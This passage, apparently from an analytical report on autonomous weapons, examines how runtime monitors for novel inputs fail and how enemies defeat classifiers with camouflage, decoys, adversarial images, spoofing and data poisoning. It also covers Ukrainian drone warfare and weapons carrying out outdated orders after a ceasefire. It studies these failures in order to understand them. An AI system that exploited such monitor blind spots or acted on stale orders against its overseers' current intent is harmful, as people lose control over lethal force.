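Engineers can also measure how far the raw image is from the training images, without relying on the classifier. Sikar and Garcez brightened the images that a simulated car used for steering. On a scale from 0 to 255, the car's steering network coped with an increase of 40, was at its limit at 80 and had stopped steering properly at 120. They propose measuring how far the spread of pixel values has moved from that of the training images, and stopping the car or handing control to a person when the difference exceeds a tested limit. This could work for glare or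 darkness, but an excavator in good light would leave the spread almost unchanged.

**Disagreement within an ensemble.** An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately for the same task, often from different starting values or different samples of the data. The networks tend to agree on familiar inputs because the training data constrain them all. On unfamiliar inputs they may give different answers, and the monitor measures how much those answers differ.

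In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) used a driving simulator to test whether uncertainty scores can warn of unfamiliar conditions. They trained driving models in one town and tested them on roundabouts, hills and odd turns that the town lacked. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and looked at the uncertainty score four seconds before it. Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble gave a useful warning, but the score from a single network did not.

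Networks trained on the same data can learn the same shortcut, though. If every network in an ensemble identifies tanks by their tracks, they will all classify an excavator as a tank. Li and colleagues studied another statistical method that estimates how uncertain a model's parameters are, and found that it became worse at spotting novel inputs as the amount of familiar training data grew. Enough familiar data leaves little uncertainty about the parameters, but the model still has no information about excavators.

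A monitor can use reconstruction error to detect new conditions. Developers train a separate network to compress a picture into a short code and rebuild the picture from it. Because the network is trained only on familiar pictures, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so the monitor treats a large difference between the original and the copy as a sign of novelty. However, the monitor may miss a new scene that is simple enough to rebuild well, such as an almost blank field of snow, and may flag a familiar street full of rubble because so much detail is hard to rebuild.

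Image generators have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues found that the restoration error of a modern diffusion model, which learns to restore pictures from noise, could be a very poor measure of novelty. One reason is that an unusual input can still come from familiar conditions. Suppose a sensor reading averages 0 in familiar scenes and 2 in novel ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A monitor with a perfect model of familiar scenes would raise an alarm at −2 because that reading is rare in them, even though it is rarer still in novel scenes. The monitor would rank a random novel reading as stranger than a random familiar one about 85% of the time. A cruder rule that treats higher readings as more suspicious would do so 92% of the time, but developers can't choose that rule unless they know that novel readings run high.

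Adding a class called "anything else" and training the classifier on examples of it only partly solves the problem. Li and colleagues tried this with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the extra examples. It then recognized bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice. Training a network to be unsure about outside examples also made it less accurate on altered pictures of objects it did know, by more than 10% in their tests. A drone's crew would want an excavator to raise an alarm and a snow-covered tank to be recognized as a tank, but training for the first can make the second less reliable.

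### What mathematicians have proved

Some of these failures have no general solution. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied whether an algorithm that trains only on familiar data can learn to detect novel data. They call detection "learnable" if, as the training set grows, the algorithm's expected loss approaches the lowest loss that any detector of the same type could reach. This must hold for every kind of novel data in a stated range.

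"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" (Fang et al., 2022) proves that no training method is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector of novel inputs if those inputs could be anything, because familiar and novel inputs may then overlap. For example, a blurred shape might be a familiar tank or a new kind of tractor. The best detector accepts the shape as familiar if such tractors are rare and flags it if they are common. The training data contain none of these tractors, so they cannot show how common the tractors will be, and collecting more of the same data would not help.

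Detection can be impossible even when familiar and new inputs do not overlap. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable in this case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Roughly, a finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and the data do not show whether a gap contains more tanks or something new. The number of possible digital images is finite, but a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades has about 10^9864 possible versions, so the exception helps little in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) applies a weaker standard of learnability, which makes detection learnable in several more cases but leaves it impossible in others, even without overlap.

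These theorems rule out a single algorithm that works everywhere, but they do not imply that every monitor fails. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under certain conditions, for instance when novel images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. The developers of a tank-hunting drone might therefore have good evidence that its monitor detects fog and open sea, but no evidence about whether it detects unfamiliar tracked vehicles.

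### When most alarms are false

Even a monitor with good test results can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one flags 90% of novel scenes and 5% of familiar ones, and 1 scene in 100 is novel. In 10,000 scenes, it would on average flag 90 novel scenes and 495 familiar ones, so about 85% of its alarms would be false.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel scenes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
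| Familiar scenes | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are real, and a tenth of the novel scenes raise no alarm. The same arithmetic applies to a vehicle detector in a town full of civilian traffic. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% while the system still detected as many novel scenes.

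A 90% detection rate is also optimistic. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the confidence scores that Li and colleagues tested detected fewer than 40% of novel pictures on average. At that detection rate, under 8% of the alarms would be real and at least 60 of the 100 novel scenes would pass unflagged. The tests used everyday photographs, so a military sensor could do better or worse.

Developers can adjust the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the monitor will then miss more changes. Checking several scenes together may work better because many changes last. After a snowfall, for example, snow appears in every outdoor scene. In 20 scenes, the monitor would raise about 1 alarm in familiar conditions and about 18 in snow. A rule that waits for 10 alarms in 20 scenes would therefore separate the two very well if errors in successive scenes were independent. Often they aren't, because one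 odd-looking barn may stay in view throughout. The rule also wouldn't catch a single excavator that appears a few seconds before an attack.

### The strike aircraft that keeps attacking

Some changes don't affect how anything looks in an image. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation called Scenario Zero, part of a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. An AI agent controls a fighter jet and has to destroy an ammunition store guarded by two surface-to-air missile launchers. The agent completes the mission as long as the missiles' range stays constant. When the researchers increase the range, the missiles shoot the jet down. The agent keeps sending aircraft without planning a new route, and the missiles destroy those too.

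Chadwick and colleagues use the scenario to illustrate the problem, so it provides no failure rate. It shows why monitoring images is not enough, because a launcher with a longer-range missile can look exactly like the old one. The change appears in the results, so the software has to compare expected losses with actual losses.

Suppose that, before the first flight, planners put the chance that missile range has grown at 1%. They expect to lose 2% of flights if the range is unchanged and 90% if it has grown. By Bayes' rule, one loss raises the probability of a longer range from 1% to about 31%, and a second consecutive loss raises it to about 95%. A program that made this calculation could stop the flights after two losses. This is much better than sending the whole squadron, but it still loses two aircraft, and it works only because someone recorded the expected loss rate.

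A monitor that flagged every change would flag some that hardly matter. Chadwick and colleagues point out that a missile that flies 51 km is technically new to an agent whose model sets the maximum range at 50 km, though the difference would probably have little effect on the mission. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) note that some new inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous, and argue that developers should judge monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch. By that standard, a monitor should ignore light snow that the classifier handles well and raise an alarm at a familiar road junction where the classifier often makes mistakes.

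### What a weapon should do after an alarm

Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers decide before deployment how a system will respond to an alarm. The right response depends partly on the cause. If a camera is dirty, a backup sensor may still give the right answer. Ferreira and colleagues note that if the object belongs to no class the classifier knows, the response should not depend on classifying it better. A weapon can then stop, return, ask a person or continue, and each option has a military disadvantage.

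A self-driving car can often stop at the side of the road. For a weapon, the nearest equivalent is usually to hold fire. If a drone holds fire over a road, a tank may escape. The drone also has to stay in the air while it waits, and its battery will run out. If an air-defence system holds fire during a missile attack, the base it protects may be hit within seconds. A ground robot can halt, but it may block the vehicles behind it and become an easy target.

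If drones return to base whenever their monitors raise an alarm, false alarms can use up most of a force's flights. Suppose a drone examines 50 scenes on its way to a target, and its monitor has the 5% false-alarm rate from the example. If the errors are independent, the drone has about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of getting through all 50 without a false alarm. A commander who wanted 10 drones over the target would have to launch about 130, even in entirely familiar conditions. The drones that turned back might have to cross the enemy's air defences again, and a one-way munition can't land. Returning also requires working navigation, which the F-22s lost at the date line.

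Asking a person preserves more missions if the radio link works and there is time to answer, but the drone's transmission may reveal its position. If an operator needs 20 seconds to judge each alarm, the 585 alarms in the example take three and a quarter hours, including two and three-quarter hours spent on false alarms. Filos and colleagues had their simulated car ask an expert driver when the models in its ensemble disagreed, and used the expert's answers to retrain it. The car succeeded more often as the expert gave more demonstrations, but they warn that this kind of learning can make a network forget what it learned earlier.

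If the weapon continues, it keeps up the pace of the attack. In the example, it would be right to ignore 85% of the alarms, but ignoring the other 15% would be dangerous. Filos and colleagues tested a more cautious way to continue, in which each network in the ensemble rates every possible route and the car takes the route whose worst rating is highest. On roundabouts, this raised the success rate from 20% for a comparable single-network method to 42%, still less than half. A drone could also continue with only part of its task, for example by filming the area without attacking.

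Whether to abort or continue depends on how bad a failure would be. Chadwick and colleagues give their agent 1 point for destroying the target without losses, 0.5 for aborting safely and 0 for failing. Suppose an attack succeeds 95% of the time in familiar scenes and 10% of the time in novel ones. If an alarm signals a novel scene and has a 15% chance of being right, continuing succeeds about 82% of the time. Continuing then earns an average of 0.82 points, against 0.5 for aborting, so an agent that maximized this score would ignore the alarm.

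If a failure counts as worse than zero, aborting becomes the better choice with these numbers once a failure does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a success does good. Losing a cheap drone might do less harm than that, but an attack on a bus would do far more. The metrics for Scenario Zero count friendly casualties but not civilian ones, so an agent with the best possible score could still make the wrong choice near a town.

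## Changes made deliberately by an enemy

If snow confuses a drone's classifier, an enemy who learns this can wait for snow before attacking, or cover tanks with something that has the same effect. Planners can use weather records to forecast how often the drone will meet snow, because snowfall doesn't depend on the drone's weaknesses. Records of how enemy tanks looked last month are a much poorer guide to how they will look next, because the enemy can change their appearance in response to the drone.

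### Average loss and maximum loss

Let S be the set of ways in which an enemy could present its tanks, and let L(s) be the share of tanks that a classifier misses under option s. If each option turns up with some frequency q(s) that has nothing to do with the classifier, the sensible measure is the expected loss:

expected loss = sum of q(s) × L(s) over all s in S

If the enemy knows which option works best and is free to use it, the sensible measure is the maximum loss:

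maximum loss = the largest L(s) for any s in S

These measures can rank the same two systems in opposite order, as in this invented example.

| How the tank appears | Share of test pictures | Tanks that A misses | Tanks that B misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered | 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Repainted | 8% | 20% | 22% |
| Under a net | 1.5% | 40% | 25% |
| Under a home-made metal shed | 0.5% | 80% | 30% |
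| Expected loss | | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Maximum loss | | 80% | 30% |

A buyer who compared averages would choose classifier A over classifier B. But once the enemy had put a shed on every tank, A would miss 80% of the tanks and B only 30%. The sheds hardly affected A's average because they appeared in only 1 in 200 test pictures.

The actual loss may be smaller than the maximum, because the enemy may not know the best option or may find its drawbacks too great. For example, tank crews may settle for nets if a shed stops the turret from turning. A would then miss 40% of the tanks, which is still worse than B's 25%.

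An enemy can also find a weakness without understanding the software. Suppose 1 in 500 possible coverings for a tank defeats a classifier. A tester who tries 50 coverings at random has about a 90% chance of finding none that do. If 2,000 tank crews each improvise a different covering, there is a 98% chance that at least one works, and other crews can copy the coverings on the tanks that survive.

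### Decoys, false signals, altered images and new tactics

An enemy can use camouflage to make a classifier miss real targets and decoys to make it select false ones. Suppose the enemy places 80 inflatable tanks among 20 real ones, and the classifier selects 95% of the real tanks and 70% of the inflatable ones. It selects 19 real tanks and 56 decoys, so if one drone attacks each selected target, only about a quarter of the drones attack real tanks.

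Both sides in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, lists decoys and camouflage among the main obstacles to automatic target recognition. Yet it also says that AI can see through disguises that deceive people, and it gives no error rates for either claim. The claims could both be true if they apply to different decoys, or to the same decoy before and after developers retrain the software.

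Jamming drowns out radio signals that a weapon relies on, such as its operator's commands or the satellite signals it uses to find its position. Spoofing replaces a real signal with a false one. A weapon can easily detect that a signal has disappeared, but a plausible false position may raise no alarm. It could also defeat a software safeguard that checks whether a target is inside an assigned area. If the weapon's own position is wrong by 5 km, the check may approve a target well outside that area.

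An enemy may also alter an image in ways that people barely notice. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes experiments in which small changes made image classifiers mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. In another experiment, researchers used a cheap projector to change the lighting on a real stop sign, and an AI system classified it as a 30-mph speed limit sign.

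Such small changes work because their effects add up. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and slightly changing any one pixel raises or lowers the classifier's raw score by 0.001. Random changes to all the pixels mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.1. If every change pushes the score the same way, it moves by 10. That is enough to overturn the result in the earlier example, where the classifier was 98% confident in "tank" but the raw score for "tank" led by only 4.

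Amoroso and his co-authors argue that a human operator should serve as a "fail-safe", since no person would mistake an altered picture of a bus for an ostrich. An operator is less help against an inflatable tank, which also fools people. The operator also can't always rely on the software's explanation of its classifications. In one experiment they cite, researchers altered a picture of a truck so that the classifier still labelled it correctly, but its explanation module attributed the label entirely to the cloudy sky.

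The evidence from Ukraine mostly concerns cruder methods than these, and some of the most effective changes involve no deception. When Russian forces invaded in 2022, a Ukrainian team known as Avengers trained models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads. The Russians then retreated from northern Ukraine, though not in order to defeat the models, and stopped moving freely along roads in most areas. According to CSIS, these changes made the footage and the models less useful. An enemy can also attack the people who operate the machines. *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, reports rapidly rising casualties among Ukrainian drone operators.

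### Why jamming encouraged autonomy

Much of the fighting in Ukraine involves first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot flies into a target while watching video from the drone's camera. Most depend on a radio link. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives figures from the author's six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025. The drone hit its intended target and exploded in 43% of sorties. Enemy jamming brought down 31%, and jamming by the team's own side, which the team had not been warned about, brought down about 3% more. The figures come from a user who was not selling drones, but they cover only one team in one heavily contested sector.

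Much of this jamming comes from portable equipment that protects an area within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable target. Terminal guidance lets a drone cross that area without a pilot's control. The pilot flies the drone towards a vehicle, selects the vehicle on the screen while the drone is still outside the jammer's range, and switches on the software, which follows the vehicle through the camera and steers the drone into it. The drone is still semi-autonomous. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) dates Russia's first use of such guidance, on the Lancet-3 loitering munition, to the second half of 2023. Ukraine demonstrated its own version in March 2024.

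Jamming of satellite signals led developers to automate navigation too. According to the Ukrainian defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), a drone can find its position by comparing the roads, rivers and terrain below with stored satellite pictures. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a similar system that can recognize a crossroads after losing its way, then either return home or fly on until it has a satellite signal again. Camera navigation makes drones less vulnerable to jamming but more vulnerable to changes in the landscape, such as those caused by snow or shelling.

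Once drones could fly the last few hundred metres without a pilot, it made sense to jam them earlier in the flight. A Ukrainian manufacturer told an interviewer in summer 2024 that the Russians had placed jammers along the front line instead of near targets, and drones were losing contact soon after launch. Autonomous guidance over the last stretch is little help if the pilot loses the video feed before finding a target. The drone must then turn back, fly on in case the link returns, or find a target by itself.

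Some developers have evidently built drones that can attack without an operator's approval. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert who said in May 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day that reportedly selected their own targets and needed no approval to strike. Homeland Security News Wire notes that the drone in the July 2026 Zaporizhzhia strike apparently had no antenna for contact with an operator.

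Jamming can remove human supervision of a drone as well as prevent it from reaching its target. If the drone is programmed to search and attack when it loses its link, jamming can turn a supervised weapon into a fully autonomous one, possibly at a place and time the operator would never have chosen.

Jamming can also be countered without autonomy. In mid-2024 Russia began using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect and which keeps a person in control. According to the Institute for the Study of War, as of June 2025 neither side had used AI-guided drones at scale, and both were turning to fibre optics instead. Jajcay notes that the cables snag on obstacles, prevent a drone from circling a target, and roughly double its cost at a range of 10 km. Other weapons have overcome jamming while still using satellites. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly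 More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers attribute the bombs' improved accuracy to upgraded satellite technology.

### How well terminal guidance works

CSIS gives the most frequently repeated estimate, that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that engage their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It describes this as three to four times the chance of success, but its ranges allow anything from 3.5 to 8 times. The figures come from interviews, many with manufacturers, and not from a trial that compared drones with and without autonomous navigation against the same targets. The navigation modules may also have gone to better units or been used on easier targets.

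Jajcay's figures allow a rough check. If enemy jamming had brought down none of his team's drones, and the drones lost to jamming had instead hit as often as the others, the hit rate would have risen from 43% to about 62%. Even if all of them had hit, it would have been 74%. To reach 80%, terminal guidance would also have to prevent other failures, such as pilots' mistakes and the loss of signal behind buildings. It could prevent some of these, but not failures caused by dead batteries or faulty warheads.

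Reports from users and some makers in 2025 were less favourable than the CSIS estimate. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of that magazine's reporting, contrasts developers' claims of an 80% hit rate with mixed results from the commander of a National Guard drone unit. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer with almost two years of testing experience called the technology "raw", according to the Institute for the Study of War. He said it normally worked on fixed-wing drones but had trouble following moving targets, and that FPV cameras couldn't recognize targets at 500 metres. CSIS gives an average recognition range of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions. Differences in cameras, targets and weather could explain much of this gap.

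The manufacturer's complaint is more than a year old, and use has grown quickly since. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it made that year. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports a tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes in 2026. It also describes official trials in which FPV drones had to fly 2 km, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it. Given that requirement, at least some systems can probably now detect and hit a target from 500 metres.

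Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, argues that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, provides some independent support, citing 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 by drones with ranges of 30 to 200 km, a class that uses AI guidance to resist jamming. Analysts counted these strikes, so the figure doesn't rest only on the ministry's word. But the count leaves out drones that missed, so it can't be used as a hit rate. It also doesn't show whether the software of the drones that reached vehicles could tell a military lorry from a civilian one.

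### Whether fast updates solve the problem

If the enemy changes the appearance of its tanks, developers can collect new pictures, retrain the model and send it to the front. Ukraine has built much of the system this requires. The Avengers team keeps a large military dataset with common labelling rules that cover details such as season and image resolution. It also keeps separate test pictures, which include tanks in unusual colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets. Approved companies can train on selected parts of the data in a protected environment. Developers have found that small models for particular cameras or tasks are more accurate than one large model.

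Combat gives developers new data, but the failures they most need to study may be the least common in it. Ukrainian soldiers upload videos of their strikes to a platform that awards points, which they can exchange for more drones. The Reset's *Drone Wars* lists 6 points for an infantryman, 40 for a tank and 50 for a rocket battery. Units therefore have much more reason to record successes than mistakes. A drone that loses its video link and then hits a decoy may leave no recording.

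The best public example of a fast update is Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies aircraft and drones by sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings and can then update every station remotely. Zvook's conditions are unusually favourable because its microphones stay in place and record the new drone whenever it flies past. The UK government's *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel* describes a British Army trial, lasting several weeks, in which developers quickly retrained models to recognize new kinds of mines and unfamiliar terrain. The mines were replicas on a base in Essex, and nobody was redesigning them to defeat the models.

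Whether developers update a model fast enough depends on how quickly the enemy adapts. Suppose the enemy introduces a new disguise every A days, and developers need U days to notice it, collect data, retrain the model and deliver the update. The model is then out of date for a fraction U/A of the time, or all of the time if U is at least A.

For example, suppose the enemy makes a change every 28 days that puts the drones' model out of date, and the drones hit 70% of their targets with a current model and 30% with an outdated one. If an update takes 7 days, the model is out of date a quarter of the time and the average hit rate is 60%. If it takes 21 days, the average falls to 40%. Developers can update faster by testing less, but this makes them more likely to release a model with a new fault.

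The Australian Army Research Centre says that forces in Ukraine adapt in cycles of weeks, while Western armed forces are used to taking years over doctrine, equipment and purchasing. The Strategist reports that Russian forces turned to mesh networks after losing access to the Starlink satellite network in 2026. In a mesh network, nearby drones relay each other's signals, which makes them harder to jam. The Strategist also reports that Ukraine responded to Russia's jet-powered drones by building faster interceptors with AI guidance. Ukrainian forces have also set out rotating barbed wire to catch the cables of fibre-optic drones.

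An enemy can also be slow to adapt. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* says that Russia is at least temporarily unable to introduce countermeasures quickly on a large scale. An army gains little from knowing how to defeat a drone until it can equip thousands of vehicles with the countermeasure, and this delay gives the drone's developers time to catch up.

Hardware takes longer to update than a model. CSIS reports that the maker of one Ukrainian targeting kit needs several weeks to a month to fit it to a new type of drone. The American company Skydio built its X2 drone to US Army requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was hardly a concern in Iraq and Afghanistan. The drone used fixed radio frequencies and did badly against Russian jamming in 2022. New training data could not have fixed the radio. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while they developed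 a replacement drone.

Fast updating probably keeps average performance much higher, but it protects less against an enemy who prepares a disguise in secret and first uses it on the opening day of an offensive. In the example with a 7-day update, the average hit rate is 60%, but on that day it is 30%. An update also comes too late for anyone the outdated model has already mistaken for a target.

### Weapons that learn in the field

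A weapon that updated itself in combat could make U very short. Public accounts of Ukraine instead describe people gathering data and retraining models before sending them back to the front. CSIS says AI on Ukrainian drones is for now limited to basic recognition and tracking. Homeland Security News Wire also says the much-discussed incidents of 2026 did not involve weapons that adapted to battlefield data.

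A weapon that learned in the field would be harder to predict, because its behaviour would depend on what it had recently encountered. If 100 drones learned separately for a month, a commander would have 100 slightly different systems, and experience with one would be less useful for predicting the others. If the drones shared what they learned, they would stay alike, but an error learned by one would spread to all of them. In either case, the original certification would soon be out of date.

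The enemy would also supply some of the data that a weapon learns from in the field. Amoroso and colleagues call attacks that corrupt training data "poisoning", and even an ordinary decoy could have this effect. Suppose a weapon starts with 1,000 pictures of real tanks and adds a picture of everything it attacks to its "tank" examples. If it attacks 300 inflatable tanks, they make up 23% of those examples, and each mistake makes the next one more likely. A person could check the pictures and remove the decoys, but that would bring back some of the delay that field learning was meant to avoid.

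Homeland Security News Wire adds that responsibility would be hard to assign if an adaptive weapon attacked a civilian car. The developer could say the weapon behaved differently when it left the factory, and the commander could say nobody had explained how it had changed.

### When opposing machines react to each other

In the cases so far, the enemy has been people who study a machine and respond over days or weeks. If the enemy's weapons are also autonomous, each side's software may respond to the other's in seconds. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that nobody could test such an encounter in advance. They imagine two swarms close together in a crisis, each programmed to react to signs of an attack. One side's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and responds, and the other side's software then detects a real response.

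Each side could test its own software thoroughly and still be unable to predict what the two would do together. Suppose side A's software launches 1.5 drones for every enemy drone it detects, and side B's launches 0.8. If A sends 10 drones, B launches 8 in response, and A then launches 12. Each full round multiplies the number by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so after 20 rounds it would be about 38 times as large. If B's figure were 0.6, each round would multiply the number by 0.9 and the exchange would shrink. A's engineers know their own figure, but whether the exchange grows depends on the product of the two.

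The missing figure is secret because publishing a weapon's rules would help the enemy exploit them. Ukrainian developers also encrypt their drones' software so that Russian engineers can't copy it from captured drones. Each side could estimate the other's rules by watching its behaviour, but the next update might change them.

Altmann and Sauer point to the stock market for evidence that such runaway reactions occur. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, share indices and the shares of several large companies collapsed, and high-speed trading programs played an essential role. Automatic rules called circuit breakers then suspended trading. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million before one of the sellers intervened.

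As the two authors acknowledge, the comparison fails in an important way because no authority stands above two hostile states. A stock exchange has an authority that sets rules for every trader and can halt all trading at once. Either state could install a circuit breaker in its own weapons, but if only one side's weapons stopped, the enemy might destroy them while they waited. Nobody can reverse an attack afterwards the way an exchange can cancel trades.

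In other ways the comparison overstates the danger. Trading programs all receive the same prices almost instantly and can place another order at almost no cost. Drones have to fly to their targets, often detect each other poorly, and run out of batteries and ammunition, so a military exchange would usually develop more slowly and stop sooner. That might give people minutes to intervene, though Cold War officers who had to judge false warnings of missile attack often had 10 to 30 minutes. The argument also covers only cases where both sides have such weapons.

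Interceptors with AI modules now track and pursue attack drones over Ukraine. The two governments are already at war, so these encounters provide little evidence about whether two opposing swarms could start a war.

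## Correct execution after the political situation has changed

Snow, decoys and jamming change what a weapon's sensors or receivers pick up, but a truce may change nothing a sensor can detect. Yet a truce can mean that nobody on the weapon's own side still wants an attack that the side wanted an hour earlier.

### The scene and the political context

Let x be the scene as the system's sensors record it. Let c be the political context, meaning the state of relations and orders that decides whether leaders want an act of force, and let r(x, c) be the action those leaders would want. A system with no information about c can only follow a rule s(x), which its designers choose for the context they expect:

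s(x) = r(x, war)

When a ceasefire begins, the right action becomes r(x, ceasefire), but the system still carries out s(x). It fails in every scene where the two actions differ. For a munition that hunts enemy radars, three scenes might look like this:

| Scene | Wanted in war | Wanted during a ceasefire | What the munition does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy radar searching an empty sky | Attack | Hold fire | Attacks |
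| Enemy radar guiding a missile at a friendly aircraft | Attack | Attack in self-defence | Attacks |
| Civilian weather radar | Hold fire | Hold fire | Holds fire |

The ceasefire changes the correct action only for the radar searching an empty sky, which the munition should no longer attack. This is concept shift, because the same input now requires a different decision. The shift affects only the decision to attack, since "enemy radar" is still the correct label and the munition still meets its specification.

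Better recognition makes this failure worse. If 20 enemy radars are searching the sky when the truce begins, a large group of munitions that detects 95% of them will attack 19, while one that detects 60% will attack 12.

A runtime monitor whose only input is x can't detect the change either. It computes a number m(x) and compares it with a threshold. If the distribution of scenes is the same after the truce as before it, the distribution of m(x) is also the same, whatever function m is. The alarm rate therefore doesn't change, and a monitor that flagged 5% of scenes during the war will flag 5% during the ceasefire.

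A truce often leaves observable signs, such as silent guns and lorries driving with their headlights on. Suppose a munition's software assigns a 1% probability to a truce, and an hour without shelling occurs 20% of the time in war and 90% of the time in a truce. By Bayes' rule, one quiet hour raises the probability of a truce to about 4%, and four in a row raise it to about 81% if the hours are independent. They usually aren't, because a lull in the fighting can last all night. An enemy who knew how the software worked could also stop firing for a few hours to protect its radars.

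Operators could tell a system by radio that the political situation has changed, but a munition that has lost its link receives no messages during either the war or the truce. Silence therefore gives it no guidance unless its designers have decided in advance what silence should mean.

### A ceasefire, a boundary and a target list

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) imagines a war between the United States and China in the South China Sea. The United States orders a handful of stealthy autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese navy ship they meet. Each side then destroys much of the other's satellite communications. Two weeks later the United Nations brokers a ceasefire, but during the armistice talks a submersible that has received no message about the ceasefire sinks a Chinese cruiser in the Strait of Malacca. American officials have to reveal that they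 can't call the submersibles off until they restore their satellites, and China breaks off the talks.

This case fits the definition well. A cruiser sounds the same on sonar before and after a ceasefire, and the submersible did what its orders specified. The scenario is invented, but it illustrates a connection that planners could easily miss. The fighting that creates the need for a truce also destroys the communication links that would carry news of it, so planners can't treat a lost link and a political change as independent events.

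The number of weapons out of contact when a truce begins depends on how long each weapon can operate. A force that launches 10 loitering munitions an hour, each able to fly for 6 hours, has about 60 in the air at any time, with an average of 3 hours of flight left. Negotiators could set the truce to begin 6 hours after the last launch, but they could hardly delay it until a submersible finished a 60-day patrol.

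A patrol drone that enforces a boundary is a harder case, because a crisis falls between war and peace and leaders may change their minds several times a day. A drone boat might have orders to warn any foreign government vessel that crosses a line and to disable its engine if it keeps coming. For months the orders match government policy, and intruders turn back. Then two warships collide nearby, and the governments quietly agree to let a coastguard cutter through so that talks can begin. Captains in the area receive the new instruction, but the drone boat doesn't, so it disables the cutter as its original orders require.

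Leys also describes a patrol scenario, but it doesn't clearly meet the definition. A Chinese drone harasses an American F-35, and an autonomous aircraft escorting the fighter rams the drone because its software detects an imminent danger. If there was no danger, the software misclassified the scene, which is the other kind of failure. If the danger was real, American leaders may have welcomed the result. The political change matters only if they would have preferred to accept the risk to the pilot that day.

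Leys expects such clashes to become more common but each to be less dangerous, because no family grieves for a destroyed drone. He contrasts the American outcry when Iran detained ten US sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December.

Sensing hardly matters when drones work from a target list. Long-range drones might carry the coordinates of 40 sites, including six oil refineries. While they are in flight, their government promises a mediator that it will spare refineries. The drones can navigate perfectly and match each building to its satellite picture, but attacking the refineries would still break the promise. Recalling every drone would also cancel 34 attacks that the government still wants.

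The definition does not cover every wrong attack on the list. If refugees have moved into a warehouse on the list, the attack is wrong because of a fact on the ground, which a better sensor or a later photograph could have revealed. If a clerk typed the wrong coordinates, the attack was wrong from the start. The definition does cover an attack on the refineries after the promise, even if a local commander still wants to burn them, because c depends on the government's orders and not on the wishes of everyone under it.

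### Horowitz and Scharre's argument

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre explain why this kind of failure matters most in a crisis in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- Commanders can't anticipate every situation that their forces will face in a contested region.
- Autonomous systems follow their programming even where the rules no longer make sense or conflict with the commander's intent.
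- People can interpret broad guidance, such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can disregard it when it no longer applies.
- Armed forces want autonomous systems partly because they can work without a communications link, and without a link nobody can recall them.
- Leaders who deploy such systems in a crisis therefore tie their own hands, because they commit themselves to actions chosen in advance, even if they would rather not take them.

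The claim about foresight is the hardest to dispute. Ten yes-or-no facts about an encounter at sea (such as whether the other ship is armed, whether it has answered the radio, and whether talks are under way) make 1,024 combinations, and nobody writes a separate instruction for each one.

Software can help planners foresee more situations. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game in which an AI system advised on a simulated conflict over Taiwan alongside a human security council. The system proposed responses that the council members hadn't considered, and they said afterwards that they would often have adopted them. It was also sometimes unreliable. Such a tool may add a few hundred situations to a planner's list, but the list will still be incomplete.

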